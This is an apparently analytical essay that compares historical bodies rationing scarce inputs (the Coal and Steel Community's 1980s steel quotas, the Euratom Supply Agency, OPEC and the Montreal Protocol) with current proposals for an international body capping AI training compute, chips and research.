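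The Commission then turned to compulsory quotas. It asked for the Council's assent on 6 October 1980 (European Commission, *Steel. Request for the Council's assent to the establishment of a system*, 1980), and the ministers agreed in principle on 30 October. Alter and Steinberg date this vote to 1981, but Hansard (1980) records a British minister describing the agreement to Parliament on 6 November 1980.

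Germany, the only government that had opposed compulsory quotas, accepted them in exchange for a policy of phasing out state aid to steel firms. It used the Commission's need for agreement to benefit its own, less subsidised industry. This was a bargain over access to a quota scheme, but the leverage belonged to a member government rather than the Commission.

The Commission set quotas for firms rather than states. It calculated what each firm had produced in a reference period, then cut that figure by a fixed percentage for each type of product. The cuts were meant to bring crude steel production in the last quarter of 1980 to 14.2% below its level a year earlier. A firm also had to limit its sales within the Community to its past share of total deliveries, measured over its best twelve months between July 1977 and June 1980.

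For example, a mill with a reference output of 100,000 tonnes and a cut of 20% could make 80,000 tonnes. If it had delivered three quarters of its steel inside the Community in its best twelve months, it could deliver no more than 60,000 tonnes there. The other 20,000 would have to be sold outside the Community or not be made.

The scheme covered crude steel and four groups of rolled products, about 80% of all steel products according to Alter and Steinberg. Firms could exceed their quotas for special steels with an alloy content of at least 5%, except stainless steel. Firms making less than 6,000 tonnes of special steels a quarter had to report their output but received no quota.

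Inspectors checked the firms' figures, and the treaty let the Commission fine a firm up to the value of its excess output. Several firms went to court. The Italian producer Rumi at first refused to admit the inspectors, because some of them worked for competing firms and might learn its business secrets. The inspection went ahead sometime after the start of December 1980, and the Commission did not change its methods.

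Rumi also objected that the scheme counted steel made in October, before the decision appeared. Advocate General Reischl, whose role was to give the judges independent advice before they ruled, proposed dismissing the case (*Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl*, 1981). He accepted the Commission's argument that firms were using only about half their capacity on average, so they could have doubled their output in October if that month had not counted.

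The other challenge came from Ferriera Padana, a small firm that made concrete reinforcing bars from crude steel it bought. A second *Opinion of Mr Advocate General Reischl* (1981) advised the Court to dismiss that case too. The firm complained that mills which had stopped working still received quotas, and that this had created a trade in them. If so, firms were paying the owners of idle mills for the right to produce. Economists call such income a scarcity rent, the extra income that people receive from holding a right to part of a limited supply. The Commission had created this rent and gave it away by basing quotas on past output.

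The Commission kept some discretion. Ferriera Padana asked for a higher reference figure because it had new equipment, and the Commission granted the request even though the firm was already suing it. As far as one case can show, the Commission was following its rules rather than rewarding loyal firms or punishing critics.

Whether the quotas limited production depended on the firm. Norman Tebbit, then an industry minister, told the British Parliament on 18 May 1981 that demand was so low that most British producers were making less than their quotas allowed (Hansard, 1981). In the few cases where a firm wanted to make more, other producers or the Commission supplied the extra tonnage. Steel prices had recovered less than the government had hoped.

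A firm whose quota exceeds what it can sell has no reason to offer anything for a larger one, so the scheme gave the Commission almost no leverage over most British producers in its first months. The quotas do seem to have constrained some Italian mills. Rumi stopped producing on 15 December 1980, about two weeks before the quarter ended, probably because it had used up its quota. Ferriera Padana complained about a trade in quotas, which suggests that some of its competitors wanted larger ones.

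Breaches of the rules on prices, quotas and subsidies remained common. Alter and Steinberg argue that governments undermined the scheme by continuing to rescue their own firms. While the Community was adopting limits on subsidies, France nationalised its steel industry to save it and Italy gave large amounts of aid to state-owned mills. They cite the economist Kent Jones, who found that firms stopped cheating on the price rules only after higher input prices made it profitable to charge the official prices.

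The industry nevertheless shrank while the scheme was in force. During the 1980s the Community's members closed many of their large integrated steelworks, which make steel from iron ore, and expanded smaller plants that make specialised products. The effect of the quotas is hard to separate from that of the slump, which would have closed many of the large works anyway. Alter and Steinberg date the end of intervention to 1986, or slightly later in countries that had just joined, though some quotas remained in force until 1988.

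### Haas's theory and the "paper tiger"

Haas had expected much more from the Community. In *The Uniting of Europe* (1958) he argued that joint control of one industry would spread to others, a process called "spillover". Once a European body made the important decisions about coal and steel, firms and trade unions would lobby it instead of their governments and begin to see their interests as tied to its success. Other industries would notice the benefits and ask for the same treatment, until governments had given up control over much of the economy.

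The spread of shared institutions could have helped the High Authority gain political leverage. If French steel firms had pressed Paris to support the Authority's plans, for example, French ministers would have found it harder to vote against those plans. Haas thought he saw this beginning. Trade in coal and steel between the six countries was growing, and associations of producers and workers were organising across borders. In 1958 the same six states created the European Economic Community, which covered nearly the whole economy.

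Alter and Steinberg think he misread the evidence. They call the Coal and Steel Community "mainly a paper tiger" and point out that the governments, having seen how it worked, gave the new Economic Community weaker means of enforcement. The High Authority could fine firms and withhold payments from states, while the Economic Community's Commission could only take a government to court for a ruling that it had broken the treaty.

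Alter and Steinberg find it hard to name any way European steel would be different if the Community had never existed. They draw partly on earlier histories by Diebold, who found little evidence that the Community had changed where coal and steel were produced or traded, and John Gillingham, who thirty years later judged its economic impact to be slight.

They attribute the weakness largely to the disappearance of the problem the Community was meant to solve. Steel sold easily in the 1950s and was never critically scarce, and German industry was in no position to dominate those of the other members. The main distortions of trade came from exchange rates, national regulations and cheap government loans, and the treaty gave the High Authority few means to tackle these. Governments wanted to protect jobs at home, and most firms were content to sell in their national markets.

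This explanation suggests some caution about the phrase "paper tiger". The phrase describes the 1950s and 1960s well, but nothing needed rationing in those years, so they do not show what the High Authority could have demanded from France if German coal had stayed scarce and America had had none to sell. But the governments rejected the High Authority's plan in 1959 even in a serious crisis, and that vote did not depend on coal being plentiful in some years and scarce in others.

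The 1980s are the best evidence on the other side, and Alter and Steinberg accept that the Community was useful then. They also credit it with negotiating with Washington on its members' behalf in the 1960s, when American steel producers complained about cheap European steel. The members presumably feared that the United States would otherwise retaliate against all of them.

They give four reasons why governments accepted steel quotas after refusing coal quotas in 1959 and a French request for crisis measures in 1975. By 1980 everyone agreed that demand would not return to its old level and that Europe had to close plants. National rescue schemes had been expensive and failed, and ministers could now let officials in Brussels take the blame for closures. Steel had become a matter for international trade negotiations, in which the Commission already spoke for the members. Finally, the treaty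 was due to expire in 2002, so the new powers would not last.

None of these reasons had much to do with pressure from the Commission. When steel slumped again in the early 1990s, firms in Italy, Spain, Portugal and eastern Germany asked it to intervene once more. By then the associations Haas had hoped for existed and had years of experience negotiating with Brussels. But Britain, France and Germany now all favoured free markets, and the governments refused. In March 1991 the Commission announced that the treaty would end on schedule.

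The treaty's expiry date helped the Commission obtain its powers, but it may also have reduced the Commission's influence somewhat. A steel firm that disliked a quota in 1980 could not wait until 2002, but a state that expected a compute body to close in five years could delay and build data centres in the meantime, and would have little reason to make lasting concessions.

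## What happened when other bodies rationed an input?

The High Authority's lack of political leverage looks fairly typical, since none of the three other bodies compared here used its control of a good to win political concessions for itself. Its trouble getting members to obey was less typical. Members of the oil exporters' organisation OPEC usually exceeded their quotas, but countries largely kept to the limits of the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty to protect the ozone layer. The Euratom Supply Agency, which oversees purchases of nuclear fuel in the European Union, seldom limits what anyone can buy.

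| | Euratom Supply Agency | OPEC | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limit | Nobody limits the total; the Agency approves contracts one by one | Member governments, by consensus | Member governments, by a two-thirds vote if they cannot reach consensus |
| Who gains the scarcity rent | Fuel suppliers, when the market is tight | Oil exporters, including those outside OPEC | Whoever holds the remaining production rights, until they run out |
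| How far members comply | Firms submit their contracts, and Hungary changed a deal after a refusal | Output was above quota 96% of the time from 1982 to 2009 | Largely |
| Influence beyond its subject | No clear case | More foreign embassies for members | Members later added gases that warm the climate |

### The Euratom Supply Agency

The six states of the Coal and Steel Community founded the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) in 1957 and formally gave its Supply Agency far more control over nuclear materials than the High Authority had over coal. Article 52 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* (2016) gives the Agency the exclusive right to conclude supply contracts for uranium ore, enriched uranium and plutonium from inside or outside the Community. Producers inside the Community must also offer their output to the Agency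 before they use, move or store it.

Under the treaty's procedure, power companies tell the Agency what they need and producers tell it what they can supply. The Agency informs all users of the offers and collects their orders. If it cannot fill every order, it divides each offer in proportion to the orders. If two power companies order 600 and 400 tonnes from an offer of 800, they get 480 and 320. This gives users a reason to exaggerate their orders. If the first company had asked for 900 tonnes, it would have received about 554 instead of 480.

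The treaty leaves the Agency little freedom to use this monopoly. It must meet every order unless a legal or material obstacle prevents it. It cannot discriminate between users based on their intended use, unless that use is unlawful or breaks a foreign supplier's conditions. It can choose the uranium's country of origin only if the user gets terms at least as good as those the user requested. Supply and demand normally determine prices, although the Council can fix them by a unanimous vote. If the Agency reports that a seller's pricing favours certain users, the Commission can also set the price of that offer. If the Agency cannot deliver in reasonable time, or can do so only at excessive prices, the Commission can let users buy directly from abroad for a year at a time. The Commission can also veto the Agency's decisions.

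One provision does make access to uranium depend on a government's conduct. If the Council finds by qualified majority that a country has promising deposits but does far too little to explore and mine them, the country and its firms lose their right of equal access to other uranium in the Community until it does better. But the conduct is still uranium mining, so even this would not count as political leverage.

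The Euratom Supply Agency says it began work on 1 June 1960. In practice, it leaves most of the buying to the market. The buyer and seller negotiate and sign a contract and send it to the Agency within ten working days. According to its *Contract management*, the Agency then normally has ten working days to sign or refuse the contract. It can also set conditions, but it has to give reasons for a refusal or a condition, and the parties can appeal to the Commission. For enrichment and other processing where the material returns to its owner, the parties only have to notify the Agency.

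In 1994 the European Commission rejected a complaint from the German nuclear operator KLE about a decision by the Euratom Supply Agency. The Commission said the Agency's simplified procedure gave users and producers "a maximum of transparency and market economy freedom". The European Union's *Euratom Supply Agency (ESA)* lists 17 staff, which is enough to read contracts but probably too few to buy the EU's nuclear fuel.

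The Agency can still change a deal by refusing to sign. In January 2014 Russia agreed to build two reactors at Hungary's Paks nuclear plant, lend Hungary up to €10 billion and supply the fuel for 20 years. According to World Nuclear News' *Paks nuclear expansion needs new fuel terms*, a reactor's builder normally supplies the first load of fuel and some later ones, but EU rules require power plants to have more than one supplier in the long term. The Agency objected to Russia being the only supplier, and the Commission upheld the objection when Hungary appealed. A Hungarian government spokesman denied that the EU had "blocked" the project, according to The Moscow Times' *EU Stands in Way of Hungary-Russia Nuclear Deal* (2015).

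The Agency signed a revised contract in April 2015, according to the project company's announcement, *Euratom Supply Agency has signed the fuel supply contract* (Paks II, 2015). The energy data firm Enerdata reports that the revision cut the period in which Russia would supply the fuel from 20 years to ten. Ten years is the longest term the treaty allows without the Commission's special agreement.

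The Agency got Hungary, a member state, to change a deal it had made with a major power, and the High Authority had few successes like that. The Agency had the Commission's support, and Hungary could not lawfully import the fuel without the Agency's signature. But Hungary gave way only on the fuel contract. It kept its Russian reactors and its Russian loan, and nothing suggests that the Agency asked for anything unrelated to fuel.

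The Agency has had less success in changing where the whole market buys. It has long advised utilities not to depend on a single supplier, but the Euratom Supply Agency's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) shows that EU utilities bought 13,667 tonnes of uranium that year and that more than 40% of their imports still came from former Soviet states, mainly Russia and Kazakhstan. By the Agency's own assessment, users "generally followed" its recommendations. In 2024 it handled 259 transactions, 17% more than the year before, and negotiated over the terms of a growing number of contracts it considered risky.

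Part of the difficulty is that refusing Russian contracts would not create another supplier. Russia's state company Rosatom has about 44% of the world's uranium enrichment capacity, and the Agency expects that replacing it could take several years.

Utilities held almost 40,000 tonnes of uranium in stock at the end of 2024, enough to refuel their reactors more than three times on average. With stocks like these, a utility can keep its reactors running this year without the Agency's favour. When prices rise, the extra income goes to mines and enrichment firms. The treaty lets the Agency charge for transactions only to cover its running costs.

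### OPEC's oil quotas

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) does try to limit supply. Oil-exporting states founded it in 1960 and began to set formal production quotas in 1982. Their governments decide by consensus, so any of them can block a quota it dislikes. If they all pump less, the price of oil rises and each state earns more per barrel. The states keep this scarcity rent, and OPEC itself gets none of it.

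Each member gains by exceeding its quota while the others keep to theirs. Suppose a country has a quota of 2 million barrels a day, oil sells for $80 and each barrel costs $10 to produce. Pumping another 200,000 barrels a day adds about $14 million to its daily profit. If the extra oil pushes the price down by a dollar, the country loses $2 million a day on the barrels it was already selling. The other exporters bear the rest of the loss.

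In 2014, the political scientist Jeff Colgan tested whether OPEC's quotas restrain its members. He found that OPEC as a whole exceeded its quotas 96% of the time between 1982 and 2009. The nine main members exceeded theirs by 10% on average, or 1.8 million barrels a day, which was more than Libya's output in 2009.

Overproduction alone does not prove that OPEC's quotas failed. Michael Levi of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, points out that governments may set quotas low because they expect cheating, and Colgan accepts this. If OPEC wants 30 million barrels a day and expects every member to overproduce by 10%, it can set quotas that add up to about 27.3 million.

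Levi finds another of Colgan's tests more persuasive. If quotas mattered, a member's output should move when its quota does. But changes in quotas explained at most 1.8% of the month-to-month variation in the output of the nine main members. The relationship was statistically significant only for Libya and Algeria.

Colgan also checked whether countries slowed their production when they joined OPEC, and found that production grew at almost the same rate before and after. Levi doubts this test because Colgan borrowed it from research on trade agreements, which countries may join for different reasons than they join OPEC.

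Colgan compared how quickly 42 oil-producing states used up their known reserves over about 30 years. Members of a working cartel should do so more slowly than other producers. OPEC members did, but the difference largely disappeared once he allowed for factors such as investment risk and reserves per person. A country with a small population and a lot of oil can pay for its government without pumping as fast as possible. In a reply that Levi published in *Does OPEC Matter?*, Colgan put his claim cautiously, saying there was "no good evidence" that OPEC is a cartel.

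*Market Power, Production (Mis)Allocation and OPEC* (Asker, Collard-Wexler and De Loecker, 2017) disputes that conclusion, using detailed data on the world's crude oil production from 1970 to 2014. In a competitive market, producers would extract the cheapest oil first. If a Gulf field that could produce a barrel for $10 holds back and a field elsewhere produces it for $40, the world wastes $30. The paper attributes between 14.1% and 21.9% of this waste, or $105–163 billion, to OPEC's market power.

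The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because cheap oil may stay in the ground either because of OPEC's quotas or because Saudi Arabia holds it back for its own reasons. Colgan accepts that Saudi Arabia probably has some market power of its own. The evidence that quotas barely affect members' monthly output is therefore stronger than the evidence that OPEC's members have no effect on the price. The Cato Institute (2023), a libertarian think tank, sides with Colgan and calls OPEC "more a political club than an effective oil cartel", partly because of cheating and the lack of enforcement.

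Oil quotas can work if somebody can enforce them. OPEC's founders modelled it on the Texas Railroad Commission, a state regulator that set mandatory production quotas for oil companies. According to the Center on Global Energy Policy at Columbia University, regulators forced Texas producers to cut output from 76% of the state's maximum capacity in 1951 to 27% in the early 1960s. They did this to keep American prices stable while vast new fields opened in the Middle East. The Texas regulators had a government's authority over the companies, but OPEC has no such authority over its members. The European Commission's power over steel quotas in the 1980s was somewhere between the two. It could fine firms, but their governments went on subsidising them.

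OPEC may nevertheless have brought its members political benefits. Colgan found that OPEC members hosted diplomatic missions from about nine more countries than comparable oil producers outside it, which is roughly the same as the effect of having nuclear weapons. Within two years of Ecuador joining in 1973, eleven countries had sent it new representatives. Ecuador left in 1992, rejoined in 2007 and gained 18 new embassies or consulates over the next five years. Colgan thinks other governments court OPEC members because they believe the organisation controls the oil price, whether or not it does.

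These correlations cannot rule out other reasons for opening an embassy, such as a country's growing trade. But if he is right, a body could raise its members' standing by seeming more powerful than its quotas make it. That standing would belong to the member governments rather than the body, and it is weaker than the ability to extract a concession.

The best-known attempt to win a political concession by withholding oil also came from governments. In October 1973, OPEC voted to raise its posted price, the official price used to calculate what oil companies owed producing states, by 70%. The next day, several Arab producers stopped selling oil to the United States to punish it for supporting Israel. Colgan (2013) points out that the two decisions were not formally linked. Oil companies rerouted shipments, and oil from other countries replaced much of what the Arab producers withheld. The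 embargo ended after five months. The United States suffered a shock but did not abandon its support for Israel.

### The Montreal Protocol

The *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987) limits each country's production and consumption of chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and aerosol cans. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. To calculate both, countries weight each chemical by the damage it does to ozone.

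The Montreal Protocol sets its limits by formula. As amended, it required industrialised countries to hold their CFC consumption at the 1986 level, cut it to 25% of that level by 1994 and end it by 1996. Developing countries had longer, and until 2010 industrialised countries could still make a shrinking amount of CFCs for developing countries' basic needs.

Basing limits on past use favoured the countries that had used the most, as the steel quotas favoured established mills. It also spared officials from deciding how much each country deserved. The right to produce could earn its holders a scarcity rent until the limit reached zero.

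Countries can also transfer production rights to each other. If one country has a limit of 100 tonnes and another a limit of 60, the first can close its factory and let the second make 160. They have to notify the treaty's secretariat of the terms and duration, but they do not need its permission, so it cannot ask for anything in return.

The member states have discretion over exemptions. They can allow production or consumption above the limit for uses that they agree are "essential", or "critical" in the case of methyl bromide, a pesticide. Some other exceptions are written into the treaty, which allows industrialised countries to use small amounts of another group of chemicals until 2030 to service old air conditioners, make rocket engines and treat burns. A country that wants a further exemption has to persuade other governments, so any bargaining power belongs to those governments.

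The Montreal Protocol lets governments tighten limits on chemicals it already covers, even if some members object. They must first try to reach consensus. If that fails, a two-thirds majority can decide, provided it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the others. The decision binds every member, usually after six months. A single government can block a lower quota in OPEC, but it would need allies to block a tighter limit under the Protocol.

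The treaty also penalised countries that stayed out. Members had to ban imports of CFCs from non-members from 1990 and exports to them from 1993. They also agreed to ban imports of certain products containing CFCs from non-members, discourage exports of CFC-making technology to them, and stop subsidising equipment that would help them produce CFCs. From 1993 a member could no longer subtract its exports to non-members when it calculated its consumption. But members may trade with a non-member that they find to be meeting the same limits, so the penalty depends more on whether a country meets the limits than on whether it has joined.

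UNEP's *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* sets out a procedure for countries that miss their targets and a financial mechanism to help developing countries meet theirs. A poor country could therefore expect help with the cost if it joined, and risked losing its supplies if it stayed out.

The ozone hole over Antarctica is slowly recovering as a result. The Wikipedia article *Montreal Protocol* gives projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica. The recovery is indirect evidence of compliance, since it does not show what each country produced. But CFCs stay in the air for decades, so the ozone layer could hardly have begun to recover if countries had ignored the limits on a large scale.

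In 2016 the members extended the treaty to hydrofluorocarbons, or HFCs, which industry had adopted as replacements for CFCs. The treaty measures HFCs by how much they warm the climate. It limits consumption in most industrialised countries to 90% of a baseline from 2019, falling in steps to 15% from 2036. This extension comes closest to influence beyond the original subject, and it resembles the spillover that Haas expected from the Coal and Steel Community. But the governments chose to amend the treaty, and the secretariat did not obtain their agreement by threatening to withhold CFCs.

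### Why the limits held in one case

Substitutes made the Montreal Protocol's limits on CFCs easier to obey. A refrigerator maker that lost its CFCs could switch to another chemical and stay in business, so its government gave up little by enforcing the ban. Where substitutes were lacking, as in some medical uses and rocket engines, the members relaxed the limits. By contrast, a government that obeyed an OPEC quota gave up oil revenue that it could not replace.

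Substitutes also reduce the leverage that a limit provides. Nobody offers much for permission to use a chemical they can replace cheaply. The High Authority had a similar problem when American coal became an alternative to Ruhr coal.

OPEC and the Montreal Protocol differed just as much in how they treated outsiders. When OPEC cuts production, exporters outside it get the higher price without cutting anything and can pump more, so each cut makes it more attractive to be outside. In 2023 OPEC's 13 members produced about 40% of the world's crude oil, which left most of the market to producers with no quota. Countries outside the Montreal Protocol lost access to the members' chemicals and markets, and they lost more as more countries joined.

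The kind of limit may have mattered too. Once the limit on a chemical is zero, any new production without an exemption is a violation, which is easier to recognise than a country pumping 10% too much oil. Three cases are too few to show which of these differences mattered most, and the Protocol had all of them in its favour.

A compute body could copy the Montreal Protocol's trade bans, and they might hurt more, because a country could lose much more without foreign chips than without foreign CFCs. But if chips are also harder to replace, members would give up more by obeying and have more reason to cheat or ask for exemptions. Whoever granted those exemptions would have far more bargaining power than the Montreal secretariat has had.

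## What would an international body cap or allocate under current proposals?

Most of the main proposals for an international body would set one limit for everybody, and none would divide a fixed total of chips or compute among states or firms. But several would also make developers ask permission for particular training runs, chip shipments or projects, and whoever gave that permission would have a lot of discretion.

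Researchers and campaigners wrote these proposals, and no government has adopted one. The most detailed draft is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for it does not yet exist.

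The proposals closest to official talks concern the military use of AI. In September 2026, American and Chinese security experts published recommendations ahead of a meeting between Presidents Trump and Xi. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, the experts wanted to stop AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons, keep humans in control of major cyberattacks, and set up a hotline for military incidents involving AI. Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI* presents an American and a Chinese view of which national security uses of AI are acceptable. Rules like these would not limit how many chips either country could buy or use.

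### Ceilings on training

The simplest proposal is to ban training above a set amount of compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (Miotti, 2023) contains a short draft treaty under which each member state would prohibit AI systems that took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to develop. For systems between 10²¹ and 10²⁴ FLOP, developers would have to show that they followed safeguards such as risk assessments, information security and outside audits. States would also have to ban human-level AI and superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in most or all areas), however little compute it needed.

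A ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP is low. A firm with 10,000 modern AI chips would reach it in about 28 hours. According to Scher and colleagues, 50 to 100 models already exceeded it by mid-2025. Miotti's ban covers possession and use as well as development, so read literally, it would require developers to withdraw all of those models.

Miotti's treaty would not create an international body at first. Members would only promise to negotiate in good faith to create an agency, and national governments would enforce the ceiling until it existed. The agency would then check compliance and adjust both thresholds, which it would need to lower as algorithms improved. A lower ceiling would apply to every developer in every member state, so the agency could not use it to reward one government or punish another. The members would also review the ceiling at a yearly conference, and the draft leaves open whether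 the conference or the agency would make the final decision.

*Taking control* (2023) proposes a route to such a treaty. The United States and Britain would first cap compute at home, and the first country to do so would draft a treaty for the others. Most of the major AI powers would sign within a year of Britain's AI Safety Summit of November 2023, but there was no treaty by then.

Scher and colleagues also propose a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, but they would give developers much less freedom below it. Developers would need approval for any training run above 10²² FLOP, and the ceiling would be 10²³ FLOP for further training of models that existed when the agreement began. A coalition led by the United States and China would administer the agreement through a staff called the Coalition Technical Body.

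The table shows how long it would take to reach these limits. The smaller cluster has 16 Nvidia H100s, a common AI chip that performs about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second.

| Training compute | Rule for new models | Time on 16 chips | Time on 10,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval needed | Up to a week | Up to 17 minutes |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring | A week to two years | 17 minutes to 28 hours |
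| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned | More than two years | More than 28 hours |

Hobbyists would rarely need approval, but a company with a large data centre would need it for almost everything it trained.

To get approval, the developer's government would report the run in advance, estimate its compute, and give the technical body access to all the training code and data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would then have to approve the run in writing at the training site. They would check that the code used only techniques on an approved list maintained by the technical body. Either inspector could withhold approval or require changes. The draft article does not limit the grounds for this, so an inspector seems free to refuse a run that met every written condition. The technical body could order a pause if the model showed worrying abilities during the run.

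The technical body could also allow runs above the ceiling for safety tests, self-driving vehicles, medical technology and anything else its director-general considered safe. Either the United States or China could veto an exception. In an emergency, the director-general could act alone to change the thresholds for up to thirty days.

A developer in Brazil, for example, could build a large medical model only if the technical body granted an exception to the ceiling, neither Washington nor Beijing objected, and both inspectors signed. Much of the bargaining power would therefore belong to two member states, just as governments hold the bargaining power over exemptions under the Montreal Protocol. The body's own officials could offer Brazil much less, because they could not promise that both governments would agree.

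### Control over chips

A training ceiling is hard to enforce if nobody knows where the chips are. Scher and colleagues would therefore require states to move every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s into declared sites within 120 days. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. A hidden cluster at that limit would have to run continuously for two years to reach the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling.

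The technical body would have power over where these chips went. Owners would have to give at least 14 days' notice before moving chips, even within one country, and wait for approval. The body could also tell a state to concentrate its chips in fewer places, and owners could not destroy broken chips without its supervision. The High Authority had no comparable power over where steel firms built.

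The draft does not limit the total number of chips. It would track new chips as factories made them, and any member could keep buying them. But the technical body could create a quota by approving or refusing shipments. If it approved every shipment to India until the country had 50,000 chips and then refused the rest, India would in effect have a quota of 50,000 that nobody had negotiated. An explicit quota would at least let India see its share and argue about it before signing.

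Scher and colleagues would let only member states lawfully own chips that could lead to superintelligence, and would use export controls to keep those chips from other states. The rule resembles the Montreal Protocol's trade bans against non-members.

The researcher Haydn Belfield has proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, that would use access to chips as its main tool. States could import advanced chips only if an international AI agency had certified their regulation of the most advanced AI. The agency would decide whether to certify a country but not how many chips it could buy. Refusal would affect a country's whole AI industry, so it would be a serious threat. But an agency that kept refusing countries with sound regulation could easily be accused of breaking its own standard.

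In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers proposed controlling which types of chip are available. Under their "hardwired pause," factories would stop making chips that can train new frontier models, the most advanced ones, but could still make chips that can only run existing models. The permitted chips would restrict certain operations that training requires and running a model does not. States would also phase out older chips so that nobody could use them to start a new race. *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*, a Nautilus article by two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, describes the pause as lasting about ten years.

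The plan would ban the same chips everywhere, but some of the permitted chips would run only approved models. In Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, members of the group mention chips with an approved model's design and numerical values built into the hardware. Somebody would have to approve the models. If a committee approved four models and factories then built millions of chips around them, the owners of those models could earn money from them for years, and a company with a slightly better model would have no chips to run it on. A committee with that power would have much more to offer companies than one that only enforced a ban on training, and far more companies would try to influence it.

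The hardwired pause would let businesses use the approved AI models. Scher and colleagues would also leave inference mostly unrestricted, because they think limits on it would need more intrusive checks. They want the halt to begin before anyone trains a model that is dangerous simply to run. If the halt came too late, the body would have to control inference as well, and its decisions would affect every company that relied on AI.

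### Limits on research

Better algorithms gradually weaken any limit on compute. Scher and colleagues cite estimates that the compute needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, holding ability constant would mean lowering a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP to about 10²² within four years, and cutting the largest cluster allowed outside declared sites from 16 chips to fewer than two within two years. Eventually ordinary computers would be powerful enough to reach the restricted level of ability. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those computers, and they think it would be wrong to try.

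Progress can also come in jumps. According to one estimate, the transformer, the design behind most of today's chatbots, cut the compute needed by a factor of about 7.2, equivalent to around two years of progress.

The proposed agreement would restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or could defeat the agreement's checks. Research on narrow uses such as self-driving cars could continue. The proposal puts the number of people with the skills to do the restricted work at only thousands or tens of thousands. Governments would watch for violations through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering.

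The power to ban research is very different from control over coal or chips. The paper accepts that such bans are normally a bad idea, but argues that this one is necessary because limits on compute alone would leave research, the other main source of progress, untouched. Whoever decided which research to ban would have a lot of discretion, since many useful methods improve both narrow and general models. Under the draft, the director-general could change what is banned for thirty days, and any longer change would need the agreement of the United States and China.

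*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes limiting the share of a company's compute that goes to "capabilities" work, which would slow research without banning any particular topic. Capabilities work includes experiments on algorithms, preparing training data and training more capable models. In the paper's example, the share of a company's compute used for this work would fall from 66% to 20%, and the share used to serve customers would rise from 19% to 51%.

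The company would log every use of its chips, sort the uses into categories and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. A third-party auditor would check the figures. Dean and Larsen suggest that companies start by including these reports in the safety frameworks they publish under SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, and later face real legal liability for false reports, for example by including them in their financial disclosures. The procedure has no role for an international body. If governments wrote the same share into a treaty, a body could employ the auditors, but it would still have no chips to allocate.

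A limit on the share of chips used for capabilities research also lets a company do more research by growing. A company with 100,000 chips that cut this share from 66% to 20% would go from 66,000 research chips to 20,000. If it grew to 330,000 chips, it could use 66,000 for research again. The plan slows companies that cannot grow quickly, whereas a compute quota would also cap growth.

Most of the plan's discretion lies in deciding what counts as capabilities work. Dean and Larsen include anything that makes models more capable, even if it also makes them safer, and accept that many cases are borderline. For example, an experiment that teaches a model to find its own mistakes probably makes it both safer and more capable. A strict auditor would count the whole experiment against the 20%, which could discourage some safety research.

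In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues prefer a similar approach for the United States. The government would set thresholds for when automated AI research becomes dangerous, and a company that crossed one would get incentives to move resources away from the riskiest work. They are not certain that slowing AI research would do more good than harm, and they want to avoid creating a regulator that could be misused, for example to concentrate power in a few companies.

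In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, Martin and Kelly (2026) also rely on independent auditors. They argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that outsiders can check. These auditors would gain influence over companies but would not decide which country got more compute.

### How much would the body decide?

| Power | Proposal | What the text fixes in advance | What somebody decides case by case |
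|---|---|---|---|
| Training ceiling | Miotti | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, regulation from 10²¹ | Later changes to both thresholds |
| Training ceiling with approvals | Scher and colleagues | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for existing models | Every run above 10²² FLOP, exceptions to the ban, approved techniques, limits of banned research |
| Quota by state or firm | None | – | – |
| Limit on the share of compute for AI research | Dean and Larsen | The share, such as 20% | Which work counts as research on capabilities |
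| Control over who may receive chips | Scher and colleagues | Members only, and declared sites for larger clusters | Every transfer of chips in declared sites |
| Control over who may receive chips | Belfield | Certified states only | Whether a state's regulation passes |
| Control over which chips factories may make | Hardwired pause | No new chips that can train frontier models | Which models the permitted chips may run |
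| Ceiling with an exemption for the body's own project | *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (2023) | Ban on advanced AI development by anyone else | What the project builds and who benefits |

Most proposals set uniform ceilings, and none in the table has a body assign shares of a fixed total. But only Miotti's treaty, before its agency exists, and Dean and Larsen's plan leave an international body with little or nothing to decide. Under the other proposals, the body decides who may do what rather than how much each state gets, and under some of them officials would make these decisions every week.

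Quotas have two drawbacks compared with a ceiling on individual training runs. Because a quota does not limit individual runs, a state with 50,000 chips could use them all on one run for a hundred days and reach about 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than 400 times the ceiling that Miotti and Scher's group propose. Negotiators would also have to agree on each state's share before signing, whereas a ceiling requires agreement on only one number.

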